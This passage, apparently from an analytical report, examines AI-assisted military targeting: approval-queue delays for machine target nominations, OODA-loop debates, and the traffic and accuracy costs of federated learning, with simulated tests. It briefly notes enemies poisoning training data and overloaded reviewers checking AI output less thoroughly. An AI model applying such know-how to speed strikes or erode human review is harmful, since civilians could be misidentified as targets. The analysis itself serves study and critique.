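The US Air Force has also paid for models of its whole process. The routine air plan runs on a cycle of days. *Improving the Kill Chain for Prosecution of Time Sensitive Targets* notes that this is too slow for mobile targets, so headquarters handle them separately. Newman, Sokoly and colleagues (2005), in *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results*, simulated this separate process with software originally meant for factories. They interviewed veterans of Afghanistan and Iraq and watched headquarters at work. In a sample run, staff took 8 to 29 minutes, averaging almost 20, to process a nomination, develop and approve a plan of attack, and release the orders. These times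 exclude the search for the target and the weapon's flight.

The same model predicted how much several new tools would help in a 2004 exercise. Software that let sensors direct one another automatically would improve the timeline by 18 to 83 per cent, depending on the scenario. A tool that read precise coordinates off an image would improve performance by 19 to 69 per cent, but only for fixed points on the ground and weapons that need such coordinates. Such wide ranges are expected under Amdahl's law, because the same step takes up a different share of the time in each scenario. Newman and colleagues warn that a tool may work very well and bring no overall gain because it has only moved the bottleneck. Their percentages are forecasts from a model that they had checked largely by showing it to the customer. They worked for a contractor that the Air Force was paying, and had yet to feed in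 the records they had just received from Iraq.

### One officer, thirty cases an hour

The first example gave approval a fixed 5 minutes, but a real wait depends on how many other nominations have arrived. Suppose one officer can decide 30 cases an hour, or one every 2 minutes on average. In the simplest model of a queue, nominations arrive at random, the time needed for each varies at random, and the officer takes them in order. The mean time from a nomination's arrival to the decision is then

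1/(capacity − arrivals)

At 20 nominations an hour, this is 6 minutes. At 28 an hour it is 30 minutes, although the officer is working as fast as before and the load has grown by only 40 per cent. At 30 or more, the backlog grows without limit. These are long-run averages, and a queue so close to capacity takes many hours to reach them, so a brief surge would cause shorter delays. Staff can also move an urgent case to the front, but this delays the others.

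Approval takes 5 minutes when there are 18 nominations an hour. Suppose the faster recognition model also finds more candidates and raises the flow to 26 an hour. Approval then takes 15 minutes, and the whole engagement takes 24.6 minutes, compared with 20 before the upgrade. With these invented figures, the upgrade makes the chain slower once nominations pass about 24 an hour.

The traffic used to be much lighter. According to Newman and colleagues, some 30,000 nominated targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq led to only 842 missions against urgent or newly found targets. Over a campaign of about a month, that is little more than one mission an hour, so hardly any queue would form. Queuing becomes a serious problem when software produces the nominations.

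At 28 nominations an hour, adding a second officer to the same queue would cut the average time per case from 30 minutes to about 2.6. But commanders may not want to give more officers the authority to approve attacks, and each extra officer needs the training and information to use it.

Otherwise, the officer can hurry, deciding each case in about 95 seconds instead of 120 to keep the 6-minute average at 28 nominations an hour. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at each piece of AI output, estimates the risk and decides how much time to spend checking it. As the queue grows, a case has to look riskier before it gets a proper check, but this threshold is lower when a missed error would do more harm. A headquarters that records only waiting times would see no problem, because the extra load reduces checking instead of lengthening the wait. The officer's pace may also vary. *Channels,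 Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which people work faster or slower depending on how busy they have recently been.

When an operator has too many cases to check fully, spending less time on each may be the worst response. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) study an operator who watches camera feeds. They assume that the chance of a correct decision stays low until a critical time, then climbs steeply and levels off. Suppose one minute gives a 20 per cent chance of being right and two minutes give 80 per cent. An operator with ten cases and ten minutes would get two right on average by spending a minute on each, but four by spending two minutes on each of five and ignoring the rest. They prove that the best policy can require the operator to drop some cases.

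The model's operator gains a point for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, which does not represent the decision to approve an air strike well. The consequences of dropping cases also matter a great deal. Nobody attacks the dropped cases when a human is in the loop, but when a human is on the loop, ignoring half the cases would let the machine decide them.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers human review of AI output where errors have very serious consequences, proposes admitting only as many cases to the queue as reviewers can handle. The backlog then stays bounded and reviewers have enough time to examine each case. Somebody still has to choose which cases to hold back, but others can see that choice and dispute it. For targeting, this would mean capping machine nominations per hour and accepting that the force will miss some targets its sensors have found.

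Evidence can also expire while a system waits for approval. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulates a group of drones and ground vehicles whose software discards threat reports after a set time. The software takes about 11 seconds from the first observation to propose a mission. When the supervisor took up to 10 seconds to approve, the system released the mission in all 20 runs at each setting. When the supervisor took 20 seconds, it never released the mission. By choosing how long reports last, the designers in effect limited how long the supervisor could deliberate. Keeping reports longer would allow more time, but the system might then act on a report that is no longer true.

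### The slower cycle

Training appears in none of these calculations because it belongs to the model-update cycle, not the engagement cycle. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) divides the use of machine learning into learning, inferring and acting, and notes that allies can cooperate in any of them. Two armies that exchange tracks share the results of inference, which they can do even if they trained their models separately. The engagement cycle contributes to the model-update cycle when the results of an attack are used as training data. For instance, once analysts establish that a destroyed "launcher" was a decoy, pictures of it become useful examples for training the next version of the model.

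The slower cycle must also keep up with the enemy. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every 30 days, and each change defeats the current model until an update arrives. The model is then out of date two-thirds of the time if an update takes 20 days, a fifteenth of the time if it takes 2 days, and all of the time if it takes more than 30. This assumes that the force notices each change at once and that every update works, so the real figures would be worse.

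Decentralised learning removes the need to bring the data together, but people still have to notice the change, label the new images and test the result, so it would not by itself cut the update from 20 days to 2. Amdahl's law applies here too. If collecting the data in one place takes 5 of the 20 days, skipping that step shortens the update to 15 days and leaves the model out of date half the time. A quick update also doesn't help if it brings in bad examples. By Verma and colleagues' approximate rule, a partner's data are worth having only if they increase the number of sound examples. Going from 1,000 images with 5 per cent errors to 1,050 with 10 per cent would reduce that number from 950 to 945.

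Suppose staff need a second look, which takes 5 minutes, in 20 per cent of cases with a current model and 60 per cent with an outdated one. Second looks then add an average of 1 minute per engagement with a current model and 3 minutes with an outdated one. Over the 30-day camouflage cycle, they add an average of 2.3 minutes with 20-day updates and 1.1 minutes with 2-day updates. Updating ten times faster therefore saves about 1.2 minutes of a 20-minute engagement.

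The effect on the approval queue could be much larger. If an outdated model produces 28 nominations an hour, eight of them false alarms that a current model would avoid, updating it cuts the mean approval time from 30 minutes to 6. This is the most promising way better training could shorten an engagement, but it only works when a headquarters is close to overload. An outdated model can also miss launchers. Those launchers never enter the queue, so the average time to strike may be short even when most of the enemy's force goes undetected.

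Running a model on the drone may also save transfer time, wherever the model was trained. Decentralised learning adds a benefit only if it produces a model better suited to the drone's surroundings, or produces one sooner.

### Does the faster side win?

Much of the enthusiasm for faster kill chains rests on Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* attributes to Boyd the view that the side that consistently completes the loop faster gains an advantage that grows with each cycle, until events overwhelm the enemy. Tom Kratman's *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles* quotes this passage and disputes it.

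Speed matters most when there is a deadline to meet. Beyond that, its value depends on how many extra mistakes it causes. Suppose one side makes three decisions an hour and gets half of them right, while the other makes two an hour and gets 80 per cent right. The slower side does better, with 1.6 good decisions and 0.4 bad ones an hour, compared with 1.5 of each for the faster side. But if every opportunity lasts 25 minutes, the slower side, which needs 30 minutes per decision, always acts too late, and the faster side, which needs 20, wins easily.

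Critics also question the emphasis on speed in the OODA loop. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) warns that processing poor or misread information faster may only hasten a bad decision. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, adds that a side may gain more by waiting for the right moment than by racing through its own loop. It also doubts whether an idea from combat between two fighter pilots still works for a large force, in which many people go through their own loops at different speeds. Some critics deny that armies follow a loop at all, arguing that armies observe and interpret continuously but make decisions only now and then.

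Boyd's defenders mostly reply that the critics are attacking a slogan. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, notes that people often reduce Boyd's work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Tremblay, a US Marine major, argues in *Shaping and Adapting* that military training has come to emphasise absolute speed and efficiency when relative speed and effectiveness matter more. Richards (2018) quotes an account in which getting inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation faster than the opponent can understand it. This test is stricter than acting first, because a quick strike on a decoy changes nothing the enemy cares about.

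TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) admits that Boyd often urged people to go through the loop faster, but argues that the loop describes how organisations learn and adapt. A force that reacts quickly but is still constantly surprised has not learned from what it observed.

If the defenders are right, the model-update cycle is closer to what Boyd meant than the engagement cycle is. In the camouflage example, when a force needs 20 days to update its model, the enemy can keep that model permanently out of date by changing the camouflage on its launchers every 20 days, but it would have to do so every 2 days if the update took only 2.

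## How decentralised learning works and what it costs

Decentralised learning sends the model to the units that hold the images, usually many times, instead of sending the images to a central computer for training, as central retraining does. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how large the model is, how much the images differ between units, and who labels them.

### One round of federated averaging

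At Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging for phones, which hold photographs and messages that are private and too bulky to collect. Training proceeds in rounds. The aggregator chooses some of the units and sends them the current model. Each unit trains its copy on its own images and returns the new parameters. The aggregator then averages what comes back, giving more weight to units with more images, and the result becomes the starting model for the next round:

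new value = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + …

Here w₁ is the value that unit 1 returns for a parameter, n₁ is its number of images, and n is the total number of images across the units taking part. If a brigade with 1,000 images returns 0.8 and one with 3,000 returns 0.4, the new value is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The aggregator repeats this for each of the model's millions of parameters. It does not receive the images, but the updates can still leak information about them.

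If every unit took a single training step per round, using all its images, the weighted average would exactly match the step a central computer would take on the pooled data. But training can need tens of thousands of steps, and sending a model after each one would overload a slow link. Federated averaging therefore lets each unit take many steps between transmissions. For example, a unit that goes through 1,000 images five times, in batches of 50, takes 100 steps. McMahan and colleagues report that this reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The result no longer exactly matches central training, which causes problems when the units' images differ.

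Averaging also works only if the units start from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two networks was better than either when they had started from the same parameters, but much worse than either when they had started from different random ones. Two networks can learn the same task with their parameters arranged differently, so averaging them number by number may produce nonsense. All the units therefore need the same model design, and a unit that has been out of contact cannot train just any model it has and send in the result.

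This method suits phones better than armoured vehicles. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part while charging on free Wi-Fi, and treated an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second as a tight limit. That speed is about 70 times what a whole Link 16 net carries in its fastest ordinary mode.

### Relays, neighbours and latecomers

A force can average models along its chain of command, which is called hierarchical aggregation. If a battalion has 20 vehicles, they send their parameters to the battalion, which averages them and forwards one model to the division, along with the number of images used to train it. The division gets the same result as if every vehicle had reported to it directly, but the long link to the division carries one model instead of 20. Battalions can also run several rounds among their own vehicles before reporting, which reduces traffic further but lets the battalions'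 models diverge.

*Decentralized Federated Averaging* (2021) studies averaging without a central aggregator, which leaves the enemy no single computer to destroy. Each unit averages with the neighbours it can reach. Suppose three units in a line hold the values 0, 6 and 12 for one parameter. After the left-hand pair average, the values are 3, 3 and 12. After the right-hand pair average, they are 3, 7.5 and 7.5. Further exchanges bring all three towards 6, the true average, because each exchange leaves the total at 18. A lost message can change the result. If the middle unit receives the left-hand unit's 0 in the first exchange but its own reply is lost, the values become 0, 3 and 12, and the units eventually agree on 5 without noticing the error. In a long chain, something learned at one end also takes many exchanges to reach the other.

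With an aggregator, the usual difficulty is that some updates arrive late. If each of 20 units has a 90 per cent chance of being in contact when a round closes, all 20 report in only 12 per cent of rounds. Tankard, Hagos and Rawat (2023), in *Asynchronous federated learning for tactical autonomy*, warn that waiting for every unit can cause long delays, and propose letting units train and report at their own pace. A late update may undo what the other units have learned since, because it was calculated from an old version of the model, so designers often give it less weight.

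The aggregator can also close the round on time and ignore updates that arrive late. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, object that this can bias the model if the slow units have unusual data. This may well happen in war, since the units with the worst links are often those nearest the enemy and may be the only ones to have photographed new camouflage. Li and colleagues instead let a slow unit send in whatever training it has completed. For allies who cannot keep to a common timetable, Verma and colleagues suggest that each partner train fully on its own data and that the partners then combine the models in turn.

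Some arrangements spread a model's work across several computers without this kind of joint training. In a split model, the drone runs the early layers of the network and headquarters runs the rest. This reduces the load on the drone's processor, but the drone has to send intermediate results for every image, so recognition stops if the link fails.

In shared inference, a unit requests a prediction from another unit's model. *Federated Inference Using Self-Generated Policy*, a paper from DAIS ITA, a research alliance funded by the American and British governments, describes a military base that has lost its central server and whose own model is too immature to classify something. The base asks nearby allied bases for better models. No parameters change, and the answer could arrive in time to help in the current engagement, which is rarely true of joint training. But if three bases run copies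 of the same model, their agreement is little more reliable than a single prediction.

### When units see different things

Federated averaging works poorly when units train for a long time between rounds on different kinds of images. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and two brigades have equal numbers of images. The desert brigade's error is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. The forest brigade's error is 2(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10 and rises four times as steeply on either side. The total error is lowest at w = 8. If both brigades train until they can improve no further, they return 0 and 10, and the average is 5. The next round starts from 5 and ends at 5 again, so extra rounds do not help. If the brigades took only one small training step per round, the shared value would move gradually towards 8.

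Client drift occurs when units' local models move away from the shared model as they train on their own data. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) cites a proof that drift persists even when every unit takes part and uses all its data at each step. More local training reduces radio traffic but increases drift, so a force with poor links has to accept either more traffic or more drift.

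Li and colleagues reduce drift with a proximal penalty, an extra cost for moving far from the model the aggregator sent. Each unit minimises

its own error + (μ/2) × (distance from the model it received)²

where μ sets how strong the penalty is. In the example, μ = 4 makes the shared value settle at about 7.1 instead of 5, and μ = 16 brings it to about 7.7. But the stronger penalty also slows training. With μ = 4, each round covers 35 per cent of the remaining distance to the settling point, and with μ = 16 only 13 per cent. The penalty buys accuracy with rounds, and rounds are what a tactical network can least afford. Li and colleagues report large gains in tests with very uneven data. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) lists alternatives, including a method that estimates each unit's drift and corrects for it.

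Researchers still disagree about how much harm differences between units' data do. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell further as the data became more different, while *Pseudo Label Exchange* notes that federated averaging provably converges under certain assumptions. Both can be true, since a model may converge without working well for every unit. In *FedAvgIm* (2026), which trains models of power-grid equipment, most units with very different data still did better than by training alone, but one was left with a large error. An army that looked only at average accuracy could miss a similarly large error in one brigade.

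Differences in labelling make matters worse. One ally may call a vehicle a "launcher" and another a "truck", or a partner may never have photographed a launcher. Verma and colleagues propose that the computer that combines the models collect statistics on each partner's data, then send back rules for converting formats and renaming labels. They also suggest that partners exchange a few samples to even out the classes. The exchange helps, but it requires some data to leave the unit, and partners whose secrecy rules forbid that cannot take part.

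One proposal for partners who cannot share any data is to record the conditions each model was trained for and combine models only where those conditions overlap. Three partners' models might become five, and software would choose which one to use in each case. This works better for data such as voltages or speeds, where the boundaries are clear, than for raw photographs, because it is hard to tell how far one army's pictures of woodland are a guide to another's.

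### Counting the traffic

In each round, the model travels to every unit and back, so

federated traffic = 2 × units × rounds × model size

This assumes that all units take part in every round. Training centrally instead requires

central traffic = units × (data per unit + model size)

because the units send their data once and receive the finished model once. The number of units cancels out of the comparison. Federated training is cheaper when a unit's data are larger than roughly twice the number of rounds times the model size.

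Sturzinger and Satyanarayanan, in *Beyond Federated Learning*, list a compact object-recognition model at 27.6 megabytes. Training it jointly across 20 units for 100 rounds takes 110 gigabytes of traffic. Traffic would be the same if each unit instead sent about 1,100 photographs of 5 megabytes each. The table compares this case with others, assuming 0.1 megabytes for a cropped picture of one vehicle and 2.25 gigabytes for an hour of drone video.

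| What the 20 units and the centre send | Total | Time on a shared link of 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, for 100 rounds | 110 GB | 25 hours |
| 1 per cent of the model's parameters, for 100 rounds | 1.1 GB | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 whole photographs per unit, once | 101 GB | 22 hours |
| 1,000 cropped vehicles per unit, once | 2.6 GB | 34 minutes |
| 10 hours of video per unit, once | 451 GB | 100 hours |

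Central training often uses less bandwidth than joint training, because few engineers would train a launcher recogniser on every second of footage. Somebody has to pick out the vehicles to label them, and the cropped images are then small enough to send. Supporters of joint training tend to compare it with sending all the video, which uses far more bandwidth. Cropping does remove the surroundings, which may help with recognition, and secrecy rules may forbid sending even the cropped images.

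Central training also requires less data to be sent when it is repeated, because the units send only their new pictures and the centre reuses the old ones. Federated training has to run its rounds again each time.

Both sides of the comparison can be reduced. If the new targets resemble the old ones closely enough, units can freeze most of the model and train only a small part, as in the table's second row. DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021) lists work on compressed updates and on "one-shot" federation, in which a partner shares a description of how its data are distributed and skips most of the exchanges. But according to Sturzinger and Satyanarayanan, a compression technique that shrank older networks by 90 to 99 per cent shrinks modern ones by only about 60 per cent.

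A slow enough radio rules out full joint training. Sending one copy of the 27.6-megabyte model would occupy a Link 16 net for 32 minutes at 115,000 bits per second, and all 100 rounds would take 89 days. Broadcasting each new model to all 20 units at once would cut this to 47 days, still longer than the enemy needs to change its camouflage in the earlier example.

### Who says it is a launcher?

A phone's owner labels data for a next-word model without noticing, because each word typed shows what the model should have predicted. McMahan and colleagues list labels that arise from ordinary use among the conditions that make a task ideal for federated learning. Drone footage of a wood comes with no such labels. Sturzinger and Satyanarayanan regard labelling in advance as a key requirement of federated learning, and the reason it does not suit a unit meeting a new and deadly threat.

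The drone's operators and the analysts who watch its video are the obvious people to label the images. Labelling 1,000 images at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours, and their headquarters may already be short of people to check nominations. Vasankari (2026), a former naval officer, argues in the doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning* that data limit military AI more than algorithms do, and that armed forces should build operators' corrections and annotations into their systems. This would spread the work out, but an operator who hurriedly accepts a wrong label from the model would feed the mistake back into training.

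Labelling is much less productive when targets are rare. In slides on gathering training data over slow links, Satyanarayanan (2023) considers objects that appear in fewer than one video frame in a thousand. An analyst who labels 1,000 frames at random will probably find one or none. Sturzinger and Satyanarayanan instead start with a weak model trained on a few examples. It picks out small pieces of the video that might show the target and sends only those to a distant person, or to a larger AI system, for labelling. If one pick in ten is right, the same 1,000 labels yield 100 examples. The drones share the confirmed examples and retrain on board.

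In one trial, with seven computers standing in for drones and a 50-kilobit link to the labeller, recognition of arbitrary "threats" in aerial photographs improved greatly within an hour. These were swimming pools and roundabouts, which are not concealed as military targets often are. The weak model also selects what the labeller sees, so a launcher disguised well enough to escape it may never be labelled. Rechecking some of the discarded video can help.

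In self-supervised training, a model does much of its learning without labels. Engineers hide part of an image and train the model to fill it in, or train it to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same. The model learns shapes, textures and the usual look of roads and vehicles from ordinary footage. It then needs perhaps a few dozen labelled images of launchers, where it once took thousands. Units could do the first stage jointly without labels, but the model would not learn from it which shapes are launchers, whose they are or whether they are plywood decoys. People must also label a separate set of images to test the result.

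Another shortcut is the pseudo-label, a label that one model predicts and another trains on. This saves people's time but can cause the same problem as echoed tracks. If one unit's model mistakes fuel tankers for launchers and the other units' models train on its labels, they will learn the same mistake, so their matching outputs will not be independent confirmation.

### The military case

Cirincione and Verma argued for decentralised learning in 2019 on the grounds of restrictions on sharing as well as weak links, and the traffic formula covers only the links. Joint training can be worthwhile even at ten times the traffic if two allies have good links but are not allowed to share their images. If the only obstacle is a slow radio, joint training must generate less traffic than the alternatives, and often it will not.

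One proposed framework sets out six regimes for deploying machine learning, according to the total uncertainty in the model and the surroundings and how quickly the operation needs an answer, and matches techniques to each. If a familiar launcher appears and a unit has five minutes to respond, it can only use the model it already has. If the launchers have new camouflage and the next operation is a week away, there may be time to gather examples and train. An unfamiliar target that needs an immediate response is more difficult, because training will probably come too late. The unit then needs a model that can at least output a measure of its uncertainty, and a person who takes that uncertainty seriously.

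Verma and colleagues' rule, that a partner's data must add sound examples, applies most directly to partners who simply hand over training data, which they also count as federated learning. Building on a simple model of learning as collecting a set of coupons, they estimate a model's precision, the share of its positive answers that are right, as

precision = 1 − C × e^(−2Q(1 − ν))

Here Q is the number of examples, ν is the share that are wrong, and C depends on the task. The estimated precision rises with Q(1 − ν), the number of clean examples.

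Suppose an army has 10,000 examples, of which 5 per cent are wrongly labelled, leaving 9,500 clean ones. An ally offers another 10,000. After removing 2,000 duplicates, the army has 18,000 examples, of which 10 per cent are wrongly labelled, leaving 16,200 clean ones. Under the rule, the army should accept the offer, even though the share of wrong labels has doubled. Of the 8,000 new examples from the ally, 1,300 are wrongly labelled, or about one in six.

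The rule would be sensible if those 1,300 errors were scattered at random. But if they are all civilian fuel tankers labelled as launchers, the model will learn to nominate fuel tankers as targets. An enemy who plants bad examples will choose the most damaging ones. Verma and colleagues limit the rule to small amounts of noise, and they also want partners to judge new data by how much it changes the model's decisions. Even 6,700 perfectly labelled pictures of desert roads may be of no use to a model working in a forest.

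Joint training is attractive because allies can keep their images secret, but that secrecy makes the rule harder to apply. The easiest check on quality is to estimate the noise from a few hundred of the ally's images. An army that receives only parameters can't do this, so it has to trust the ally's own figures or test whether the combined model improves.

American officials have since taken up the idea. Slides from the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies (2024) call for "Continuous, Defended, Federated Learning" at the edge, to avoid collecting data in one place. Shaneman, George and Busart (2022), in *Scaling distributed artificial intelligence/machine learning for decision dominance in all-domain operations*, expect distributed AI to be much faster because it would no longer depend on people to gather and prepare data for a central system. That seems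 optimistic about labelling, which people would still have to do. DAIS ITA, where much of the early work took place, described its products as basic research, with demonstrators at a low level of technical readiness. Justin Neroda, a vice president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told Janes that training at the tactical edge was "relatively non-existent" in current systems, though he expected more of it.

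### Other ways to keep a model current

Sturzinger and Satyanarayanan describe the usual practice as training a model centrally and then sending it out. This is convenient, and having all the images in one place also lets engineers find mislabelled ones, balance the numbers of desert and forest images, and fill in missing classes. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems of joint training disappear when the data is centralised. Testers also have only one model to examine before anyone relies on it.

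One objection to central updating is that it is slow. In *New Paper*, a Carnegie Mellon summary of research on multi-domain operations, Blakley (2023) warns that relying too much on static, cloud-centred updating leaves commanders unable to adapt when threats change and bandwidth is scarce. But central updating need not be slow. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), from a German research institute, contrasts equipment that armies buy over decades with AI models that need updating within hours or days, and proposes a continuous cycle of design, simulated testing and release. The institute has its own research to promote, and says that many of the civilian tools involved still need testing under jamming and attack. Even so, a force that spends most of its 20-day update on paperwork and testing would gain more from such a cycle than from decentralised learning that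 leaves its images where they are.

A unit can also fine-tune its model alone, using its own recent images. *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (2023) describes this option, in which users measure the model's uncertainty, select data and retrain the model themselves. Nothing has to cross the network, and the model is not averaged with models trained on other units' terrain. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), a sales presentation for federated-learning software, claims that centrally trained models lose local patterns. Plain federated averaging also produces one model for everybody, so this is at least as strong an argument for local tuning as for Scaleout's software.

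When each unit tunes its model only on its own data, a battalion that has seen 12 launchers has little to learn from and cannot benefit from the data of a brigade that saw 200. A model first trained on desert data may also perform worse in the desert after a unit tunes it only on forest data. After a few months, 20 units could have 20 different models, and someone would have to test them all. A reasonable compromise is to train a common model centrally or jointly, let each unit adjust a small part of it, and keep the original as a fallback.

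Large general models may make much of this retraining unnecessary. Engineers train them once on large, varied sets of images and text, and users can then describe a new target in words or show the model a few pictures. *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, from the American engineering laboratory Draper, presents flexible target recognition as an alternative to gathering data, retraining and redeploying whenever the target changes. A few reference pictures take up less than a megabyte, so a headquarters could send them over links that could not carry 100 rounds of training. If such a model can recognise the new camouflage from five photographs, there is much less reason to train jointly.

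That condition may well not hold for overhead, infrared or sonar images of things that seldom appear in public collections. Vasankari finds that armed forces depend on commercial models that do not match their needs, and proposes that allies use federated learning to build their own general military models. A general model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 14 gigabytes. If 20 units trained all of it for 100 rounds, they would exchange 56 terabytes, which would take more than a year over the 10-megabit link. National data centres connected by fast cables could handle this traffic, and the forward units would then receive a smaller finished model or train only a small add-on.

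## Simulated tests of decentralised learning

Researchers have tested decentralised learning on problems that resemble those of a tactical network, mostly with simulated radios or with ordinary computers standing in for drones. The most informative tests compare joint training with units that each train alone, to measure how much the units gain by cooperating. They also compare it with a central computer that trains on everyone's data, to measure how much accuracy a force loses by leaving the data where they are.

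### Sixteen radios and two kinds of signal

*Hierarchical Federated Learning for Unsupervised Waveform Classification over Tactical MANETs* (Thornton and Jakubisin, 2026) simulates 16 radios in a mobile ad-hoc network (MANET), where radios relay one another's messages without base stations. The radios move around a square 2.5 kilometres wide at 1 to 15 metres per second, roughly the speeds of soldiers on foot and light vehicles. They pick up short stretches of two kinds of signal that anyone searching for an air-defence radar needs to tell apart: chirps, which sweep through a range of frequencies and are typical of radars, and OFDM, a format common in communications.

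The radios learn without labels. Each trains a model to compress a noisy signal into 64 numbers and rebuild the clean signal from them, which works well only if the numbers capture the signal's structure. The simulator can supply the clean signal because it added the noise itself. A real radio receives only the noisy version, so it would need a substitute for the clean signal, such as a clearly received signal to which it adds noise.

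Training lasts 80 rounds of 10 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes of simulated time. In the hierarchical version, the radio with the most links acts as the server, and four well-connected radios average their neighbours' updates and each send it one combined update. In the flat version, every radio's update travels separately to the server. Thornton and Jakubisin compared both with federated training over perfect links and with central training. To score each finished model, they fitted a simple classifier to its 64 numbers using labelled test signals, then measured the classifier's accuracy on other test signals. This score is called probe accuracy, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

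| Training | Updates lost | Probe accuracy, mean and standard deviation over five runs | Attempted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 21% | 95.6% ± 1.5 | 3.77 gigabits |
| Flat | 34% | 93.2% ± 5.1 | 4.51 gigabits |
| Federated, perfect links | None | 94.0% ± 2.1 | 3.61 gigabits |
| Central | Does not arise | 99.3% ± 0.3 | Not counted |

Losing one update in five did surprisingly little harm. The hierarchical version scored 1.6 points higher than federated training over perfect links, but that gap is about as large as the spread between runs, so five runs are too few to show that it is better. Its results varied less between runs than those of the flat version, which matters to a force that will train its model only once.

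Central training had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for the hierarchical version. The difference becomes important when the signal of interest is rare. The test used equal numbers of both signals. If only 100 of 10,000 intercepted signals came from radars, and each model's error rate were the same for both kinds of signal, the hierarchical model would correctly label about 96 of the radars and wrongly label about 436 other signals as radars. Only 18 per cent of its "radar" labels would be right, compared with 59 per cent for the central model. Staff would also have about three times as many "radar" labels to check with the hierarchical model.

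The experiment was also fairly easy in some respects. It left out interference and competition between radios for the same channel. In a separate trial with four signal types, even a centrally trained model could not reliably separate two similar communication formats. Thornton and Jakubisin worried that a whole cluster's work would be lost if one message from its relay failed, so they tested a less reliable network in which the hierarchical version lost 51 per cent of its updates. The hierarchical version still did at least as well as the flat one, but they ran this test only once.

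### Sending updates or sending signals

The hierarchical version's 3.77 gigabits over 800 seconds is an average of 4.7 megabits per second. That is about 40 times the capacity of a whole Link 16 net in its fastest ordinary mode, and about 370 times that of Link 22's UHF channel. On Link 16, the traffic would take 9 hours instead of 13 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the total counts a relayed message again at every hop, and distant pairs of radios in a real network might transmit at the same time. The total also appears to cover only the updates sent to the server, so sending the shared model back would add to it. Still, this training needs broadband radios, such as the private 5G networks in NGC2.

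Would it be cheaper to send the signals themselves? Each radio has 512 stretches of signal, called frames, and each frame has 128 samples made up of two values. At 32 bits per value, the signals of all 16 radios come to

16 × 512 × 128 × 2 × 32 ≈ 67 million bits

If the radios collected these frames once and reused them throughout training, sending the frames to a central computer would take 67 megabits. Federated training over perfect links took 3.61 gigabits, 54 times as much.

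But the simulator creates new signals as training goes on. If it creates 512 new frames per radio in every round, the raw signals come to about 5.4 gigabits over 80 rounds, and federated training sends a third less data. The two methods send the same amount of data at about 340 new frames per radio per round.

The result also depends on how engineers compress the data. Thornton and Jakubisin reduce each value in an update to 8 bits. Doing the same to the raw signals would cut the 5.4 gigabits to 1.3, and central training would again require less transmission, although this might degrade weak signals. A real receiver that takes a million samples per second fills 512 frames in less than a tenth of a second, so a radio could never forward everything it receives. As with drone video, the realistic alternative to joint training is to send well-chosen excerpts.

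### Four drones and seven kinds of target

Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, come closer to the problem of finding a launcher. They work for Sherpa.ai, which makes the federated-learning platform they tested, so they had an interest in a good result. They divided a public set of military drone photographs among four computers, each representing a drone, and gave each a different mix of targets. They then trained models separately on each computer, jointly through federated averaging, and centrally on all the images.

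The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. A model earns a high score by finding most of the objects with few false alarms. A detection counts if the model names the object correctly and draws a box that overlaps the true one by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area that the two boxes cover. These are the averages over ten runs for the best of the four small models they tried:

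| Targets | Each drone alone | Federated | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven kinds | 0.467 | 0.714 | 0.732 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 0.526 | 0.768 | 0.840 |
| Radars | 0.359 | 0.603 | 0.681 |
| Soldiers | 0.493 | 0.652 | 0.614 |

The company's headline figure is a relative gain of 52.89 per cent, from 0.467 to 0.714. Joint training closed 93 per cent of the gap between training alone and training centrally, but only 77 per cent for rocket launchers. A force that mainly wants to find launchers would therefore lose more by not pooling its images than the overall average suggests.

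Much of the gain comes from comparing joint training with a weak baseline. A drone training alone had, on average, a quarter of the images, so almost any method of using the rest would have helped. In practice, a drone would more likely carry a model that a contractor had already trained centrally on military images. The study doesn't test whether joint training beats that model, either as supplied or after some tuning on the drone's own images. It also starts with labelled images, so it doesn't address who would label new ones.

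A mean average precision of 0.714 also cannot be converted into the number of false alarms an analyst would see in an hour, because it combines results across many confidence settings and a headquarters has to choose one. At a low setting, the detector finds more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers and sends them to the approval queue.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also timed the training of a slightly older model on ordinary processors without graphics chips. Central training took 4 hours 30 minutes and federated training took 2 hours. When they limited each drone's link to 600 kilobits per second, federated training took 3 hours 20 minutes, with similar accuracy.

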